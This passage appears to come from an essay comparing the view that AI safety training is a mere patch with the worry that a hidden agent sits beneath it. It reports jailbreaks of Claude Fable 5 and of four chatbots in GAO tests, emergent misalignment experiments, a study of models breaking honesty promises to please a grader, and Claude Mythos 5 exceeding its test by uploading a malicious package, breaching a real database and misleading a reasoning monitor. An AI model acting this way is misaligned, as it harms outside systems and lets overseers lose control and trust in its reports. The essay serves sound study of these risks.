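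It is harder to test whether a model has any grasp of harm, partly because people disagree about what would count. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the modest standard of whether the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless text. Partway through an answer, the method inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart there, and became easier to tell apart as the answer went on. The signal was much weaker in the model's internal state at the words it was generating.

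The models therefore contained information that an answer was harmful while they were still writing it. A jailbreak doesn't prove that a model lacked this information, because a model can produce a harmful answer even though its internal state marks the answer as harmful. In that case, the fault lies in how the information affects the model's behaviour. This doesn't show that the models understood the harm, since the signal might reflect subject matter or tone, and a network doesn't necessarily use all the information it contains.

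### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 a disputed jailbreak led to the shutdown of two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

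The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The security specialist Bruce Schneier was more critical in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), stressing how quickly someone had bypassed a restriction that was supposed to prevent cyberattacks.

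Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* conceded much of the general point. Anthropic suspected that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, though thousands of hours of testing had not yet produced one for Fable. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. Its strategy was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to watch for any that worked.

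Marcus agreed that the government was asking for the impossible but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, he wrote that "next-token predictors simply aren't built for safety" and called this a problem with generative AI in general. He argued that society could either restrict language models until a better technology arrives or live with the consequences. He also repeated a warning he and Katie Conrad published in January 2024, that almost any guardrail risks being too restrictive or too permissive.

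The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new external filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. This fits Marcus's picture closely, because Anthropic repaired the case that had caused the trouble and made the guardrail more restrictive. It is weak evidence about RLHF, though, because the filter is a separate program.

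The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests were right.

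### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, produced more troubling evidence. In spring 2026 it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It gave two of the chatbots a scenario about a bomb and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The chatbots assembled existing information in hours, when the work might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

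Every platform refused, removed material or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. Markus Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, recounts further details from the full report in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026). The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. Their prepared prompts failed on all four platforms, and they succeeded only when they improvised in reply to the chatbots' answers. OpenAI later reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its policies. By that count, more than 99% of the responses complied, yet GAO still obtained what it regarded as a viable plan.

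GAO's tests show that a determined amateur could defeat the guardrails of four major products. They don't give a failure rate, because investigators ran only one test on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO did not disclose which platform gave which result, and all four companies told GAO they had since improved their safeguards. The chatbots refused when the danger was plain, so the tests don't suggest that they couldn't recognise it. They failed to stay consistent over a long conversation, much as models did in the Assistant Axis study, although GAO's tests can't show whether the cause was the same.

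### Does a higher price answer Marcus?

Despite these failures, there is evidence that jailbreaks have become harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

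Safeguards have improved unevenly. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who tests safeguards at the institute, reported that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the improvement to companies' effort and investment, "not model capability". The companies had added external filters and extra training for the few kinds of request that worried them most.

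This is better evidence for Marcus than most of the jailbreaks he cites. If models refused because they understood harm, more capable models should be harder to jailbreak on every subject, and a model that resists for five hours on one subject should not fail in ten minutes on another. Models seem to be protected on the subjects where developers have worked to protect them. But that protection covers more than the particular wordings developers have seen, since the testers were looking for new jailbreaks, and blocking only the known ones would not have made their search take 40 times as long. It is unclear how much of the gain came from training and how much from filters, so the figures are better evidence about guardrails as a whole than about RLHF.

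A security measure can be worthwhile even if it only makes attacks harder. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled burglar, and nobody calls a good safe superficial because it would eventually open. But a burglar has to break into each safe separately, while anyone can reuse a published universal jailbreak with almost no effort. The hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak therefore protect the public only until the first finder shares it. After that, safety depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds, which is why Anthropic began keeping Fable users' data for 30 days.

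GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) similarly concludes that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, and that safeguards need continuous development and significant resources. Marcus is therefore right that the patching has no foreseeable end. For fraud or routine hacking, where attackers weigh cost against profit and defenders can recover from some losses, a guardrail may only need to make misuse difficult enough that it isn't worthwhile. For a biological weapon, one success could be too many, and several hours of expert time adds little work for a group prepared to spend months on the rest. Making jailbreaks harder also protects only against the dangers that developers have thought to invest in.

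## How does the patch claim differ from the shoggoth worry?

Marcus's patch claim is that guardrails cover a chatbot's failures one by one without giving it any understanding of harm. Many people who fear an AI takeover also think safety training is superficial, but they worry that a model may have goals of its own, which post-training hides but doesn't change. The usual image for this worry is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster holding up a smiley-face mask.

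### Where the monster came from

The shoggoth is a monster from a story H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931. Lambert writes in *What’s With the Shoggoths?* that Lovecraft's shoggoths were bred as servants, then developed minds of their own and rebelled.

Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* traces the first drawing to 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Someone on Twitter had written that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3 and so had modified it to be understandable. The user @TetraspaceWest replied with a drawing of two shoggoths, one representing GPT-3 and the other, with a small smiley mask, representing GPT-3 plus RLHF. In February 2023 another user, @anthrupad, drew a version that showed the stages of training, with the monster's body as pre-training, a human face as training on demonstrations, and a smiley on top as RLHF. Elon Musk posted a version that month,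 which got 72,000 likes before he deleted it.

Lambert thinks the image is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models. People who shared it disagreed from the start about whether the monster wants anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for more than two decades, wrote of an "actual shoggoth" with a motivation. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in January 2023, saw no agent there. He argued that GPT simulates how texts continue, much as physics determines how events unfold, and that RLHF had only narrowed it to simulating one character. He thought the danger lay in that character, because a superintelligent AI simulating a helpful assistant might take over the world to help people more effectively, including people who didn't want help.

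### Is anyone behind the mask?

In March 2023 Robert_AIZI, a user of the forum LessWrong, questioned whether a model has a true self in *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*. He compared the search for one to a shell game in which the swindler has already removed the ball. A model can play either a friendly assistant or a monster, and he saw no reason to regard the monster as more real. He proposed that a language model is "a giant pile of masks".

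The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that masks don't compute anything, so something underneath has to do the acting. Gwern also attributed many jailbreaks to the model's difficulty playing two roles at once. If a user asks a chatbot to play a grandmother who tells bedtime stories about making napalm, the grandmother tends to replace the assistant, because the training text contains almost nothing written by an AI assistant pretending to be a grandmother.

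Gwern is right that something must do the computing, but this doesn't establish that it has goals. Robert_AIZI had asked for evidence of an aim that a model pursues across all its characters, as a vain actor might use every part to become famous. Nobody in the discussion offered such evidence. One commenter suggested that the underlying aim was something like predicting the next word, but that aim is equally compatible with good and bad characters, so it gives little help in judging whether a model is safe.

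In February 2026 Marks and colleagues set out the range of opinion more carefully. Under their persona selection model, a chatbot's behaviour comes largely from the Assistant, a character that post-training selects from those learned in pre-training. They are not sure that this theory is complete. If it is, anyone who fully understood the Assistant's traits and aims could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

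On the shoggoth view, the model itself is an agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Just as an actor playing Hamlet could have Hamlet demand higher pay for actors, a shoggoth could distort the Assistant's behaviour to serve its own goals, which might make no sense to a human. In an extreme situation, it could drop the part altogether. On the operating-system view, by contrast, the model is a neutral simulator. Any goals belong to the character, and the model no more pursues them than the laws of physics pursue people's goals.

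The router view falls between these. It holds that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the chatbot misleads its users even though neither character lies, and a test of the characters' honesty would not detect the problem.

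Marks and colleagues offer some evidence on both sides. Outside the chat format, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file. This counts against a strong shoggoth view, because an agent with steady aims should show some sign of them outside the chat format too.

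A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that the model is a neutral simulator. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a probability puzzle (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Across 50 variants, the base model typically put the odds near even. Believers in the shoggoth can conclude that the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, while believers in the simulator can answer that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters.

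The researchers also accept that the answer may change. Networks that learn chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone become strongly goal-directed without a human character to imitate, so much heavier post-training could give a language model goals that don't belong to any character.

### Marcus and the doomers

Marcus rejects the shoggoth view. In the February 2023 post on ChatGPT, he wrote that there was "no homunculus in the box" and "no thinking moral agent inside". In June 2025, discussing a test in which models had taken actions that could kill someone, he said that no language model "wants" to kill people, but that one could still issue instructions that would be deadly if carried out.

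But in the 2023 post Marcus also described ChatGPT as "like an alien life form", and said that people are deceiving themselves if they think finite amounts of data could align such systems with humans. He shares the sense of strangeness that made the shoggoth popular, but by "alien" he means that the system is unlike a human mind, not that it has alien plans.

The disagreement became explicit in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training favours systems that pursue goals, because these do better on many tasks, and that developers cannot choose what the goals will be. They conclude that a superhuman AI would almost certainly have goals other than human welfare, and would defeat humanity as reliably as a chess program defeats a person. In a review for the Times Literary Supplement, Marcus called the book "deeply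 flawed" and the situation worrying, "but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". He summarised his position as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a note introducing the review.

A year later, in the post calling for a boycott, Marcus still thought extinction unlikely, because humans are resilient, genetically diverse and spread across the planet, and would fight back. He was more worried about catastrophe, and named AI-designed pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on infrastructure. He summed up his view as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high." His reasons for doubting extinction work better against accidents than against the opponent in the book, which would adapt to any resistance. But the book's argument depends on training producing stable goals, and Marcus's complaint about these machines is that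 they are unreliable.

| | Patch claim | Hidden-agent worry |
|---|---|---|
| What lies beneath the training | A text predictor with no aims and no grasp of harm | An agent whose aims the training hid or failed to change |
| What a jailbreak reveals | Refusals never rested on understanding | The friendly character is not the whole system |
| What greater capability does | Leaves the unreliability in place while people hand over more power | Makes the agent better at hiding its aims and achieving them |
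| What failure looks like | Erratic mistakes, some of them catastrophic | Good behaviour until the agent no longer needs it |
| Remedy | A different kind of AI that reliably follows instructions | Ways to inspect or shape a model's aims, and a halt until they exist |

The two positions lead to different judgements of a clean record. If chatbots went ten years without a serious failure, Marcus would have to admit he was wrong about their reliability. Someone who fears a hidden agent could remain just as worried, since a patient agent would also behave well for ten years. This makes the worry hard to refute, which is a reason to prefer experiments that test for aims directly.

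The two camps want similar policies for now. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI. Marcus also wants a pause, but sees no need for a permanent ban, even on superintelligence.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it hostile on subjects unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Berg and Rosenblatt, who run research and management at AE Studio, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It took twenty minutes, $10 and a few examples of code with security holes. *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, their 2025 article in the Wall Street Journal, presented emergent misalignment as evidence of the shoggoth.

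They then asked the model more than 10,000 neutral questions about the futures it would like for various groups of people. The original GPT-4o gave only positive answers. The retrained model's answers sometimes called for the eradication of Jews or of white people, and one described a future with members of Congress as puppets under its control. Its answers were hostile 10% of the time for Arabs, 7% for Muslims, and less than 5% each for Christians, Buddhists, Hispanics and black people. Extreme hostility towards Jews was nearly five times as common as negative remarks about black people. Berg and Rosenblatt concluded that post-training is easily removed "face paint" on an alien intelligence, and that more of it would only add another superficial layer.

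Their own results fit this reading badly. The hostile answers about white people ranged from hatred of them to white-supremacist fantasies, and a single agent with settled goals would be unlikely to want both. The retrained model also sometimes stayed helpful and sometimes refused. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a model with emergent misalignment differs from a jailbroken one because it can still refuse direct harmful requests. If the retraining had removed a surface layer of safety training, those refusals should have disappeared too.

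Marks and colleagues attribute the effect to what the code implies about its writer. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious or careless, so training on that code makes the Assistant more like that person in everything else. Unlike the face-paint reading, this explanation predicts that the hostility should not appear if the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, because writing it is then no longer a sign of bad character. Researchers tried this with the same code, and the model did not become broadly misaligned.

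Marks and colleagues also describe evidence from inside the model. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger in the misaligned versions. They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening this "toxic persona" pattern. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The model's hostility therefore seems to have come from villains in its training text rather than from a creature with plans.

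Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly, so something that shapes the outcome is already there before that training. A shoggoth would explain this, but so would a set of characters the model can play.

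Emergent misalignment also gives Marcus some support, since a few pages of text undid so much expensive training. But his explanation of why this happens fits the result awkwardly, because insecure code and hatred of an ethnic group share no wording. He could reply that malicious coders and hateful talk go together in the training text, as yellow and school buses do, and that a "character" is only a large bundle of such correlations. The experiments can't rule that out. But if the bundle governs behaviour on questions the training never covered, the developer has to choose the right bundle rather than patch bad answers one at a time.

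### Working for the grader

Colin Fraser offers a version of the shoggoth that Marcus might accept. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Fraser describes Claude as a fictional character and the shoggoth as its author, which rolls weighted dice to produce text "statistically likely to please The Raters". Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores answers during training.

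The two motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so to separate them the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets described what each party wanted but never how a model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers taught the copies this through training because a capable model might treat the same claims in a prompt as signs of a test.

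Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. The measure is a simple difference:

rate of broken promises when the grader rewards completion − rate when the grader rewards honesty

The researchers applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 points in an early version (40% and 24%) to 78 points in a late one (87% and 9%). Across 14 other coding tests, on neutral matters such as which quotation marks to use, the model also increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

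The team checked the method by training three other models to please a known party. The test identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

Of these experiments, this one best supports the hidden-agent worry, because the late model's honesty depended on what it expected to score well. If a model refuses dangerous requests because it expects a grader to reward refusals, it may stop refusing when that expectation changes. Further safety training might then teach it more about graders without changing its priorities.

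But the tendency grew during training, so the result fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training creates the unwanted goals better than it fits the shoggoth drawing, in which training covers up a monster already in the base model. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Only a model doing the second would be a hidden agent in the full sense. A defender of the persona theory could also describe the model late in training as playing a student who cares only about marks.

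This study is harder to reconcile with the patch claim. The model picked up a belief about graders from documents and acted on it in a programming task, which is difficult to describe as matching the wording of a request. But the study used coding tasks and versions of o3 that OpenAI had given no safety training, so its results do not show how the released model behaved.

### The 2026 break-ins

Models did real damage in the break-ins during security tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, one of which it had found only in August. Claude's instructions in each test wrongly stated that it had no internet access.

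In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had to steal a secret from a fictional company. It decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software. It spent hundreds of steps trying to register an email address, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Mythos used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation.

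When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% of it to be real in its reasoning. The investigators also restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and gave it stronger signs that the internet was real. It then acknowledged this possibility in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still went ahead with the upload in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route.

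Anthropic describes these faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models, and no goal beyond the assigned task. One of the other models, an internal research system, stopped its attack when it recognised its target was real, but carried on in most re-runs.

Marcus's word "unreliable" describes much of this well. When the investigators reminded Mythos to leave all other systems alone, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time if three turns had passed since the reminder. His claim that models don't understand their instructions fits less well, since copies of the same model could read the evidence correctly. A system that works around obstacles for hours to reach an objective also behaves as if it had an intention, whether or not it "wants" anything.

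The incidents are evidence against a hidden agent in these models, but not strong evidence. The tests had told Claude to attack something, so an agent with secret aims had no need to reveal them. Small signs also pointed to a gap between what Mythos wrote and what it represented internally. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the investigators described their question as private, against 13% otherwise, and measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were overconfident relative to its internal state. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records for a separate investigation.

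Anthropic then checked whether its monitoring would have caught the attacks. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos incident, because the monitor accepted Mythos's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The investigators found no evidence that Mythos knew its reasoning was misleading, so a model may be able to fool its overseers without secretly planning to.
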